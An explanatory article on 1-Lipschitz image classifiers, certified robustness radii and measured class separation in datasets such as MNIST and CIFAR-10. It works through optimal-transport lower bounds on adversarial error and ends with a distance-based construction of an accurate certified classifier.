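# Separation of image datasets and the existence of accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers

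## Lipschitz classifiers, certified radii and the disputed cost in accuracy

A Lipschitz classifier's scores can change only at a limited rate as its input changes. Because of this limit, one can compute for each image a distance within which no change to the pixels will alter the predicted label. Ordinary neural networks offer no useful guarantee of this kind, and changes too small to see can often make them mislabel an image. Networks with this guarantee have so far been less accurate, and since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether that loss is avoidable.

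One argument that this loss of accuracy is avoidable rests on the distances between images. In standard datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), images with different labels differ by much more than the changes researchers make to test robustness. A function can therefore change gradually from one label to another in the empty space between the classes and still label every image in the dataset correctly. Much of this argument is easy to prove, but it is less clear how much follows from it.

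### Images as points in space

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. An MNIST digit is then a point in a space of 28 × 28 = 784 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 photograph is a point in 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two images depends on the norm used to measure the length of their difference. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute pixel difference.

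An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation δ added, deliberately chosen to make the classifier get it wrong. The perturbation radius ε caps the length of δ. On CIFAR-10 a common cap is 8/255 in ℓ∞, while work on Lipschitz networks mostly uses 36/255 in ℓ2. A robustness figure means little without its norm, because these two caps allow perturbations of very different sizes. The ℓ∞ cap lets an adversary shift all 3,072 values by 8 grey levels out of 255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, some twelve times the ℓ2 cap of 0.141. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation at the ℓ2 cap would move each value by less than one grey level.

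### From the Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Loosely, it is the steepest slope of f anywhere. A 1-Lipschitz function has a constant of at most 1, so if the input moves by 0.2, the output moves by 0.2 or less. The local Lipschitz constant applies the same test only within a small ball around one input.

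A classifier is called 1-Lipschitz when its score function is 1-Lipschitz. With two classes, the classifier takes the sign of a single score f(x). With more classes, it computes one score per class and picks the class with the largest score. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that the term refers to these continuous scores. The label itself cannot be a Lipschitz function of the input if the classifier uses more than one label, because it jumps at the decision boundary.

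Suppose a two-class classifier predicts the sign of a 1-Lipschitz function f, and f(x) = 0.3. A perturbation of length 0.2 can lower the score by at most 0.2, to 0.1, so the sign stays positive. Changing the sign requires a perturbation of length at least 0.3. The certified radius is therefore |f(x)|, or |f(x)|/L for a function with Lipschitz constant L.

With several classes, the certified radius depends on the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the certified radius in ℓ2 is the margin divided by √2·L. The factor √2 appears because two scores can change at once. Suppose L = 1 and a perturbation δ lowers the correct score by a and raises a rival score by b. The vector of scores moves by at most ‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ ‖δ‖². Under this constraint, a + b is largest when a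 = b, where it equals √2·‖δ‖. The correct class therefore keeps the highest score as long as ‖δ‖ is below the margin divided by √2.

With two scores g₁ and g₂, the single score (g₁ − g₂)/√2 is itself 1-Lipschitz and its absolute value is the same radius, so the √2 is not a penalty for having more classes. The divisor depends on the norm. It is 2 for a network that is 1-Lipschitz with both inputs and scores measured in ℓ∞, because each score can then change by the full ‖δ‖. It is also 2 if we know only that each score is 1-Lipschitz separately.

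Suppose a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 gives a photograph of a cat scores of 0.80 for "cat", 0.45 for "dog" and less for every other class. The margin is 0.35, so the certified radius is 0.35/√2 ≈ 0.247. This exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, so no perturbation within that budget can change the predicted class.

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56, a conventional image network, and for a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin fell slowly, and its certified radius was about 0.24.

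### Robust accuracy, certified accuracy and separation

Robust accuracy at radius ε, which some papers call astuteness, is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of length up to ε. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds. Attack algorithms give an upper bound, because they search for perturbations that cause errors and may miss some. Certified robust accuracy, the share of images with a correct label and a certified radius of at least ε, gives a lower bound.

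A test set might contain the cat and three more photographs. The network labels one of the three correctly with a margin of 0.25 (radius 0.177), another correctly with a margin of 0.15 (radius 0.106), and the last one wrongly with a margin of 0.50. Its accuracy is 75%, but its certified robust accuracy at 0.141 is 50%, since the image with radius 0.106 falls short. Its true robust accuracy is either 50% or 75%, depending on whether that image withstands every attack within the budget. The wrongly labelled photograph has the largest certified radius of the four, but it doesn't count towards robust accuracy because a certificate guarantees only that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

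The last definition concerns only the data. A dataset is r-separated if every two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. If two such images are exactly 2r apart, the point halfway between them is at distance r from each, and any label a classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of them. No classifier can therefore protect both images beyond a radius of r, half their separation.

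Comparing the raw distance with ε therefore overstates the room for robustness. On CIFAR-10, for example, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes of 0.212, nearly seven times its ε of 0.031. The radius that can be protected is half that distance, 0.106, which is still a little over three times ε.

### Building and training 1-Lipschitz networks

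Every standard feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody can compute it exactly for large networks. An upper bound is easier to compute. The constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so multiplying bounds for the individual layers gives a bound for the whole network. For a linear layer, the ℓ2 constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

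On a network with ordinary training, this product can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that it overstated the constant of a small network by a factor of about 40. The certificate became useful when they trained the same architecture to keep its margins large relative to the bound. The factor fell to about 1.4, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

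Most current designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. They lean heavily on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the constraint enters:

- In the loss, a penalty pulls each weight matrix towards orthogonality. This is simple, but the result is only approximately orthogonal.
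- In the parameterisation, a fixed formula turns any freely chosen matrix into one that stretches nothing, so every setting of the parameters is admissible.
- In the optimiser, each training step moves along the surface of orthogonal matrices and never leaves it.

ReLU, the usual activation between linear layers, replaces negative values with zero and so discards part of the signal. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort values within small groups, which preserves the vector's length. Standard attention, the core operation of transformers, is not Lipschitz, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

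A 1-Lipschitz network not trained for margin gives valid certificates, but the certified radii are close to zero. The usual remedy is a loss function that penalises an image until its margin exceeds √2·ε, or a smoother version in which an offset sets the target margin and a "temperature" sets how sharply the loss changes with the scores. The certificates also depend on the accuracy of the bound on L. The power method, a popular way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early understates L and inflates every radius.

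The best of these networks have improved a lot. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. With additional computer-generated training images and a larger network, the figures rose to 92.7% and 81.7%. A two-billion-parameter version reached 57.0% and 41.2% on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. If the separation argument is right, some function scores 100% on both measures for the CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255.

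### The dispute over accuracy

Most of the case that robustness reduces accuracy comes from two 2018 papers, which make different claims. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, wrote that Lipschitz-based approaches "suffer from some representational limitations" that may hold back their performance. Their evidence concerned ReLU networks whose Lipschitz constant is bounded layer by layer. Even when such a network represents the absolute value function, the bound overstates the function's slope. When they penalised this bound on MNIST, accuracy fell and the certified region eventually stopped growing, on both training and new images.

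The same paper contains an early version of the opposing argument. Huster and colleagues proved that if images with different labels are more than c apart, some Lipschitz function classifies all of them correctly under any perturbation shorter than c/2. They criticized the tools for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant, and hoped for architectures that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound. They also warned that the existence of such a function does not mean it is easy to learn, and that their own construction would probably do badly on new images.

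Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training, in which the network learns from worst-case perturbed images, lowers ordinary accuracy once the training set is large. They then constructed a data distribution on which every highly accurate classifier must have poor robust accuracy, whatever its architecture, training algorithm or amount of training data. Photographs may not resemble that distribution, and Tsipras and colleagues allowed that perfectly accurate and robust classifiers might exist for a particular benchmark.

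Yang and colleagues replied with the distance measurements from four image datasets. Apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the classes in each dataset are separated by more than 2ε, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. They concluded that the trade-off is "not inherent" and comes from current training methods.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) quoted the sentence about representational limitations as a misconception. They proved that 1-Lipschitz functions can produce essentially any decision boundary and can therefore achieve zero error on separated classes. Unlike Yang and colleagues, however, they described accuracy and robustness as "often antipodal" objectives, because a classifier that gives up some accuracy can gain larger certificates on the images it still classifies correctly.

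The disagreement continues. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) write in *LiST* that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 "often hinders the network's expressivity", and in their experiments a network with constant 1 was much less accurate than one with constant 32. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that, with no limit on classifier complexity, the robust classifier's decision boundary deviates from the ideal one by at most order √ε, or order ε when the ideal boundary is regular enough. This deviation is small when ε is small, but it is not zero in general.

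### The links of the separation argument

Much of the confusion comes from running several claims together. Laid out in order, the argument needs all of these:

1. Images with different labels in the dataset are at least 2r apart, for some r larger than ε. This is an empirical measurement, and anyone can repeat it with an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search.
2. Given those distances, some 1-Lipschitz function labels every image correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This is a theorem, and its proof builds the function explicitly from the distances.
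3. Some 1-Lipschitz neural network comes close enough to that function to keep its labels and nearly all of its radius. This is a theorem for certain architectures with a single output score. For networks with a vector of scores, Brau and colleagues describe the general approximation question as unresolved. Nor does bare existence settle how large the network must be.
4. Some training procedure finds such a network from the available images, and the network remains accurate and robust on new ones. This is an empirical matter for real images, and it is where practice falls short. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit their training images robustly but then do much worse on images they have not seen.

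Applying the theorem beyond the measured images requires a further assumption. The measurement covers a finite sample, but accuracy usually refers to the distribution behind it, and nobody has measured that distribution's support (the set of all inputs it can produce). Yang and colleagues acknowledged this. They expected high robust accuracy to be possible on the existing test sets because they thought close pairs of images from different classes were too rare to appear there. They extended the conclusion to the whole distribution only under the assumption that the sample represents its support. Even for the test sets, the function that the theorem guarantees to be right on every image is constructed using the test labels.

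## Measured distances between classes in image datasets

The argument starts with the distances between classes, which Yang and colleagues measured in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes).

### Nearest neighbours in the ℓ∞ norm

For every training image, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in ℓ∞. They used an exact search because faster approximate searches can miss the closest pair. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, this search covers about 1.1 billion pairs. The smallest of these distances is the minimum train-train separation. They also found the nearest training image with a different label for each test image, and the smallest of those distances is the minimum test-train separation.

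| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Minimum train-train separation | Ratio to 2ε | Minimum test-train separation | Ratio to 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 0.812 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 0.220 | 3.5 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 1.5 | 0.110 | 1.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 18 | 0.224 | 22 |

The train-train figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few faulty images, described below. The ratios use 2ε because a classifier can be equally robust around two images from different classes only up to half the distance between them. The ratios exceed 1 in every row, though by much less for SVHN than for the other datasets.

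These ratios depend on the choice of ε as much as on the images. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses an ε of 0.3 for MNIST, three times the value in the table, which lowers the ratio from 3.7 to 1.2. The ratio of 18 for Restricted ImageNet is high mostly because its ε is only 0.005, little more than one grey level out of 255. With the CIFAR-10 value of 8/255, it would be 2.9. Both ratios stay above 1 after these changes, but the table is not a reliable ranking of how well separated the datasets are.

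Because pixel values run from 0 to 1, no ℓ∞ distance can exceed 1, and an adversary with ε = 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. MNIST is close to that ceiling. On average, a training image lies 0.990 from the nearest image of another class, presumably because the digits are almost pure black and white and two different digits nearly always have ink against blank background somewhere. In CIFAR-10 the average is 0.479, more than twice the minimum, so the closest pair is far from typical. (With randomly shuffled labels, the CIFAR-10 minimum drops to 0.125.)

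Yang and colleagues did not report the distances between test images of different classes. Those images must also be far enough apart for a classifier to be robust on the whole test set. It would be surprising if their minimum distance were smaller than the train-train minimum. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images form about 45 million pairs with different labels, a twenty-fifth of the number in the training set, and a minimum over fewer pairs tends to be larger. The same effect probably explains why the test-train minimum is larger than the train-train minimum in all four datasets.

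### Duplicates and wrong labels

In its raw form, SVHN has a minimum separation of zero because one photograph appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. The next closest pair is an image labelled 5 and a very noisy image labelled 1, whose label Yang and colleagues judged to be clearly wrong. After they removed three of the 73,257 images, the minimum rose to 0.094. The 257,748 training images in Restricted ImageNet include three duplicated photographs, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, along with two very noisy images.

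When two identical images have different labels, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Such duplicates lower the best possible ordinary accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy by the same amount, so they create no trade-off between the two. Close but non-identical images with different labels do create a trade-off, because a classifier can label both correctly but cannot be robustly correct on both.

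Removing only three images eliminates every conflict in SVHN at ε = 0.031, so some robust classifier misclassifies at most three of the 73,257 training images (0.004%). For Restricted ImageNet, the figure is eight images (0.003%).

No images had to be removed from MNIST or CIFAR-10. A distance of 0.212 is 54 grey levels, so any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 levels in at least one of their 3,072 values. This rules out exact copies with conflicting labels, but not near-copies such as the same photograph shifted by a pixel, because a small shift across a sharp edge can change a value by far more than 54 levels. Such a pair would look like a labelling error to a person, but it wouldn't affect the separation argument, which depends only on pixel distance.

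### From ℓ∞ distances to ℓ2 distances

Most Lipschitz networks have certificates in ℓ2, but Yang and colleagues measured distances in ℓ∞. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses ℓ2 radii of 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The ℓ2 distance between two images is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance, because the sum of squared differences includes the square of the largest one. The ℓ∞ measurements are therefore lower bounds on the ℓ2 distances, but weak ones. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 36/255 requires a separation of twice that, or 0.282, and the ℓ∞ measurement guarantees only 0.212. The gap is larger on MNIST, where a radius of 1.58 requires a separation of 3.16 and the ℓ∞ measurement guarantees only 0.737.

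In CIFAR-10, an offending pair would be two images with different labels that are less than 72 grey levels apart in ℓ2 but differ by at least 54 in one value. The squared differences of the other 3,071 values would then sum to less than 72² − 54² = 2,268, which is less than one per value on average. The images would therefore look identical apart from one colour value in one pixel. The ℓ∞ measurement cannot exclude such pairs, but there are unlikely to be many.

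*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding et al., 2023) reports, for each class, the average ℓ2 distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in another class. On MNIST this average ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0, and on CIFAR-10 from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks. For both datasets, half of the smallest average is well above the usual perturbation radius, although a few pairs of images could still be very close.

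In 2018, Huster and colleagues summarized the distances differently. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found the distance c that 95% of the images keep from every other class, and applied their existence theorem to those images alone. This is safe but excludes more images than necessary, because it removes both members of every close pair when removing one would be enough.

### The lowest error any classifier can reach

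Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to compute exactly how much error the close pairs make unavoidable. For a finite set of images from two classes, their method gives the lowest error that any classifier could achieve against an adversary with radius ε. The minimum separation gives only the radius at which this error first rises above zero, while their method also shows how fast it increases at larger radii.

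With k images from each class, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every image of the first class and every image of the second, which gives a k × k matrix.
2. Replace each distance by 1 if it is greater than 2ε and by 0 otherwise. A 0 marks a conflict: the adversary can move both images to the same point.
3. Pair each image of the first class with a different image of the second so that the total cost is as low as possible. This is the same as fitting in as many conflicting pairs as possible.
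4. If m of the k pairs are in conflict, the average cost is C = (k − m)/k, and the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2 = m/2k.

For a small example, suppose that each image is a single number. Class A has images at 0, 2 and 7, and class B has images at 1, 10 and 14. The distances are:

| | B at 1 | B at 10 | B at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| A at 2 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| A at 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

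At ε = 0.4 the threshold is 0.8, no images conflict, and the lowest error is zero. At ε = 0.6 the threshold is 1.2, and the image B at 1 conflicts with both A at 0 and A at 2. A one-to-one pairing can use B at 1 only once, so m = 1 and the lowest error is 1/6. The best classifier protects every image except B at 1. Setting aside every image that has a conflict, as with the 95% figure, would exclude three of the six images. At ε = 1.6 the threshold is 3.2, A at 7 also conflicts with B at 10, and the lowest error rises to 2/6.

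No classifier can beat this figure, because the m conflicting pairs have no image in common and any classifier makes at least one error on each pair. By a classical theorem about matchings, when every conflict joins an image of one class to an image of the other, the largest number of conflicting pairs with no image in common equals the smallest number of images whose removal eliminates all conflicts. A classifier can therefore achieve the figure by making errors only on those m images.

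The name "optimal transport" comes from the third step, which finds the way to move one class onto the other that moves the least probability mass farther than 2ε. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the result for arbitrary distributions as well as finite sets.

### Results for two classes

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST), using 2,000 training images per class. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

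In ℓ∞, the lowest error for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was zero at nearly every radius tested below 0.5, the radius at which any image can be turned entirely grey. For CIFAR-10, it rose above zero only at radii above 0.2. This is almost twice the radius of 0.106 that follows from Yang and colleagues' table, but the two figures are compatible because the first comes from 4 million pairs of cats and horses, and the second from the single closest pair among all ten classes.

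In ℓ2 distance, CIFAR-10 needed a much larger radius than the other two datasets before the lowest error reached 50%, so by this measure its classes are the best separated. The order was reversed when Bhagoji and colleagues ran adversarial training on the same pairs of classes. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. The reversal may be partly because ℓ2 distances tend to grow with the number of pixel values, and a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many as an MNIST image. The distance between classes is a poor guide to how hard it is to train a robust network.

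Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of essentially the same formula and applied it to CIFAR-10 classes 3 and 5 (cats and dogs). The lowest possible error was still zero at an ℓ∞ radius of 40/255, five times the usual one, and at an ℓ2 radius of 3, about 21 times the usual one. Taken literally, the ℓ2 result means that no cat in the data lies within a distance of 6 of any dog. They warned that the underlying distributions might not allow zero error at such large radii, and computed bounds for versions of the data blurred with Gaussian noise.

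### Ten classes at once

With more than two classes, looking at pairs is not quite enough. Suppose three images from different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 1. At ε = 0.5 the adversary can bring any two of them together, but it cannot bring all three to one point until ε reaches 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. Between these radii, a classifier that may choose labels at random can get each image right with probability 1/2 by splitting its choice evenly between the two classes that meet at a given point. Above 0.577, where all three images can meet, the three probabilities of a correct answer add up to at most 1, so their average falls to 1/3.

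Dai and colleagues turned this into a general method. They build a "conflict hypergraph", which is a graph whose edges can join more than two points. Each image is a point, and an edge joins any set of images from different classes that the adversary can move to one common location. Let q_v be the probability that the classifier labels image v correctly under the worst attack, and let p_v be the weight of that image in the dataset. The best classifier then solves

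maximise Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the images in each edge.

This is a linear program, a kind of problem for which standard solvers exist, and the lowest error is 1 minus its maximum.

For ten classes the full program is too large to solve, so Dai and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds on the error. The lower bound comes from ignoring edges that join more than two, three or four images, and the upper bound comes from a theorem about sets of points with no edge between them. At small radii the two bounds are nearly equal. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, including 3 million edges with three images and 10 million with four did not change the lower bound. Three-way conflicts like the one in the triangle example therefore do occur, but they hardly matter at the radii researchers use. Ignoring them shortened the calculation at ε = 4 from nearly three hours with triples to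 about three minutes with pairs alone.

On the full training sets, Dai and colleagues report a lowest error of zero for MNIST at ℓ2 radii of 1.52 and 2.0, and for CIFAR-10 at 1.0 and 2.0. In a separate calculation for the digits 1, 4 and 7, they found a lowest error of 0.45% at radius 2.0. Those three digits make up about 30% of MNIST, so the error for all ten digits at that radius must be at least 0.14%. At least one of the reported zeros must therefore be rounded.

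If the other zeros are exact, the lowest error first rises above zero between 1.52 and 2.0 on MNIST, and between 2.0 and 3 on CIFAR-10, since conflicts certainly exist at 3 there.

This largely settles the ℓ2 question for CIFAR-10. A lowest possible error of zero at radius 1.0 means that images with different labels are more than 2 apart, about seven times the separation needed for a radius of 36/255. Even if rounding hides a few exceptions, they would make up a negligible share of the dataset. MNIST is less certain because the usual radius of 1.58 is slightly above the 1.52 that Dai and colleagues checked. The lowest possible error at 1.58 cannot be larger than at 2.0, where it rounds to zero, but a few digits with different labels may well be too close together.

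The figures for the digits 1, 4 and 7 also show what happens once the error has left zero:

| ℓ2 radius | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3.0 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4.0 | not computed | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The error rises steeply, from almost nothing at a radius of 2.0 to a level that makes the task nearly impossible at 4.0. The last column compares test images with each other, which Yang and colleagues did not do, and for these three digits the result is close to that for a training sample of similar size. The full training set gives a higher error than 1,000 images per class at every radius where both figures exist, because a denser sample contains more close pairs. The errors therefore depend on the particular collection of images,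 and a larger collection from the same source would probably give somewhat higher ones.

Conflicts are also spread very unevenly over the classes. On MNIST at radius 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 are much harder to separate than any others, which fits how people write these digits. On CIFAR-10 at radius 4, the hardest pair is bird–deer, and bird–frog and deer–frog also have high errors. Cats and dogs look more alike to a person, but they are not among the hardest pairs. Pixel distance probably reflects similar backgrounds and colours more than similar animals.

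Classifiers were far from these limits when Dai and colleagues made the comparison. The best certified model they found had an error of 27% on MNIST at radius 1.52, and 60% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0. The limits come from training images, while a certified model has to handle new ones, but the gap also appeared on the training images. On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), at a radius where the lowest possible error is close to zero, adversarial training could not get the error much below 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing.

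### Other loss functions

These calculations count errors, but networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake much more than an uncertain one. According to Dai and colleagues, earlier work had already bounded cross-entropy for two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the theory to cross-entropy with any number of classes, and to several other losses.

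For an adversary with a fixed radius, the constraints are the same as in the conflict hypergraph. Only the objective changes, from the average of q_v to the average of log q_v. For a finite dataset this is still a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one.

The two losses treat a conflict differently. Suppose one image of a cat and one of a dog conflict with each other and with nothing else. If we count errors, every way of dividing the probability between the two labels gives an average error of 1/2. Under cross-entropy, only the even split is optimal, and it gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per image. If the dataset has no conflicts, every q_v can equal 1 and both losses are zero. The minimum therefore becomes positive at the same radius for both losses, and the separation of the classes determines that radius. The advantage of the cross-entropy bound is that researchers can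 compare it directly with a network's training loss.

García Trillos and García Trillos also considered an adversary that has no fixed radius but incurs a penalty proportional to the distance it moves an image. If the penalty for moving an image by a distance d is d/τ, each output of the best classifier under cross-entropy has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/τ. This bound follows from the form of the penalty, so they did not have to impose it.

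### Removing the conflicting images

A dataset with a few conflicting images does not meet the strict definition of r-separation, but it is easy to repair. Some of the researchers in Yang and colleagues' study had earlier proposed adversarial pruning, which removes training images until the remaining classes are r-separated and trains a classifier on the rest. They intended it for methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, which label an image by comparing it with stored examples. Yang and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that, under certain conditions, several of these methods approach the highest possible robust accuracy when trained on pruned data.

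A non-random classifier can protect a set of images at radius ε exactly when no two of them conflict, so pruning as few images as possible to clear all conflicts gives the lowest error such a classifier can reach. In the example with six numbers, pruning at ε = 0.6 removes B at 1 and leaves five images, each at least 3 away from the other class. For two classes, the pairing method quickly finds the smallest set to remove. For more than two, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but it can be solved by hand when there are only a few conflicts, as in SVHN.

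The separation argument still works when a dataset contains a handful of bad images, because they can be pruned. The claim is then that some smooth function correctly labels all but a few images, rather than every image, and the pairing method or the linear program gives the number of exceptions.

Removing conflicting images, which even the best classifier cannot always get right, doesn't seem to help with training neural networks, at least in the one test that Dai and colleagues ran. They removed these images from CIFAR-10 at the very large ℓ2 radius of 3 and trained on the rest. The error on the whole training set, including the removed images, was 64%, compared with 57% when they trained on everything. At the usual radius of 36/255, CIFAR-10 has practically no conflicting images.

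## Building a perfectly accurate 1-Lipschitz classifier from the distances

For an r-separated dataset, a short formula gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that labels every image correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The formula uses only the stored images, their labels and the input's distances to those images, so it requires no training. The proof holds in any norm, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

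### Two classes

Let X+ be the images of one class, X− the images of the other, and dist(x, S) the distance from an input x to the nearest member of a set S. The classifier predicts the sign of

f(x) = ½ [dist(x, X−) − dist(x, X+)].

The proof has four steps:

1. The distance to a set is 1-Lipschitz. Let z be the member of S nearest to x′. By the triangle inequality, dist(x, S) ≤ ‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − z‖ = ‖x − x′‖ + dist(x′, S). The same holds with x and x′ swapped, so the two distances differ by at most ‖x − x′‖.
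2. The score f is 1-Lipschitz. If the input moves by δ, each of the two distances changes by at most δ. Their difference changes by at most 2δ, and half of it by at most δ.
3. Every image gets the right sign and a score of size at least r. An image in X+ is at distance 0 from X+ and at least 2r from X−, so f ≥ r. For an image in X−, the same argument gives f ≤ −r.
4. The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz score is |f(x)|, so it is at least r for every image.

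At an image in the dataset, |f| is half the distance to the nearest image of the other class. Only the images in the closest pairs have a radius of r, and images farther from the other class have larger radii.

Yang and colleagues use the same function divided by r. The score in their Theorem 4.4, [dist(x, X−) − dist(x, X+)]/(2r), has Lipschitz constant 1/r and absolute value at least 1 at every image. Multiplying it by r changes the constant to 1 and the minimum absolute value to r, without changing any label. The certified radius, which is the minimum absolute value divided by the Lipschitz constant, is r in both versions. Yang and colleagues state the Lipschitz property only for balls of radius r around the data, although step 2 holds everywhere.

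The theorem also covers perturbations of length exactly r, which is slightly too much, because such a perturbation can reach the midpoint of the closest pair, where the score is zero. This makes no practical difference when ε is well below r.

### An example in the plane

Suppose each image has only two pixel values, and ignore the limit of 1 on their size. Class + has images A = (0, 0) and B = (0, 3), and class − has C = (4, 0) and D = (10, 0). Distances are Euclidean. The closest pair from different classes is A and C, at distance 4, so r = 2.

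| Image | Class | Nearest image of the other class | f | Distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | C, at 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | + | C, at 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | − | A, at 4 | −2 | 2 |
| D | − | A, at 10 | −5 | 7.3 |

If A moves one unit towards C, to (1, 0), its distance from class + rises to 1 and its distance from class − falls to 3. The score drops from 2 to 1, which is as fast as a 1-Lipschitz function can change. After another unit the score is zero.

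The last column shows how far each image is from a change of label. The decision boundary is the vertical line x = 2 up to y = 1.5, and then follows the sloping line 8x − 6y = 7, whose points are equally far from B and C. (It bends again higher up, too far away to matter here.) The certificate is exact for A, B and C. For D it guarantees a radius of 5, but the nearest boundary point is 7.3 away, because C lies between D and the other class and moves the boundary farther from D.

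### More than two classes

With several classes, the obvious score for class i is −dist(x, class i), so the classifier predicts the class of the nearest image. Up to scaling and a change of sign, this is Yang and colleagues' multi-class construction. An image of class y scores 0 for its own class and at most −2r for every other, so its margin is at least 2r. Each score is separately 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius is half the margin, which is again at least r.

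In many Lipschitz networks, the whole vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, a stricter condition that the vector of distances can fail. Suppose ten classes have one image each, at the points 1, 2, …, 10 on a line. Moving the input from 0 to −1 increases all ten distances by 1, so the vector moves by √10 ≈ 3.16. Dividing all the scores by √10 would fix this, but the usual certified radius for such networks, the margin divided by √2, would then be only about 0.45r.

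A better solution is to cut each score off at distance r:

sᵢ(x) = max(0, r − dist(x, class i)).

At most one of these scores is nonzero at any input. If two were nonzero, the input would be less than r from images of two different classes, and those images would be less than 2r apart.

Now suppose the input moves by δ. If only one score is nonzero along the way from start to finish, the vector changes by at most δ, because that score is 1-Lipschitz. The other case is that class i has a score a > 0 at the start and class j has a score b > 0 at the end. The starting point is then r − a from an image of class i, and the end point is r − b from an image of class j. These two images are at least 2r apart, so

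2r ≤ (r − a) + δ + (r − b),

which simplifies to a + b ≤ δ. The ℓ2 length of the change in the vector is √(a² + b²), which is at most a + b and therefore at most δ. The vector is 1-Lipschitz as a whole, and so is the difference between any two scores.

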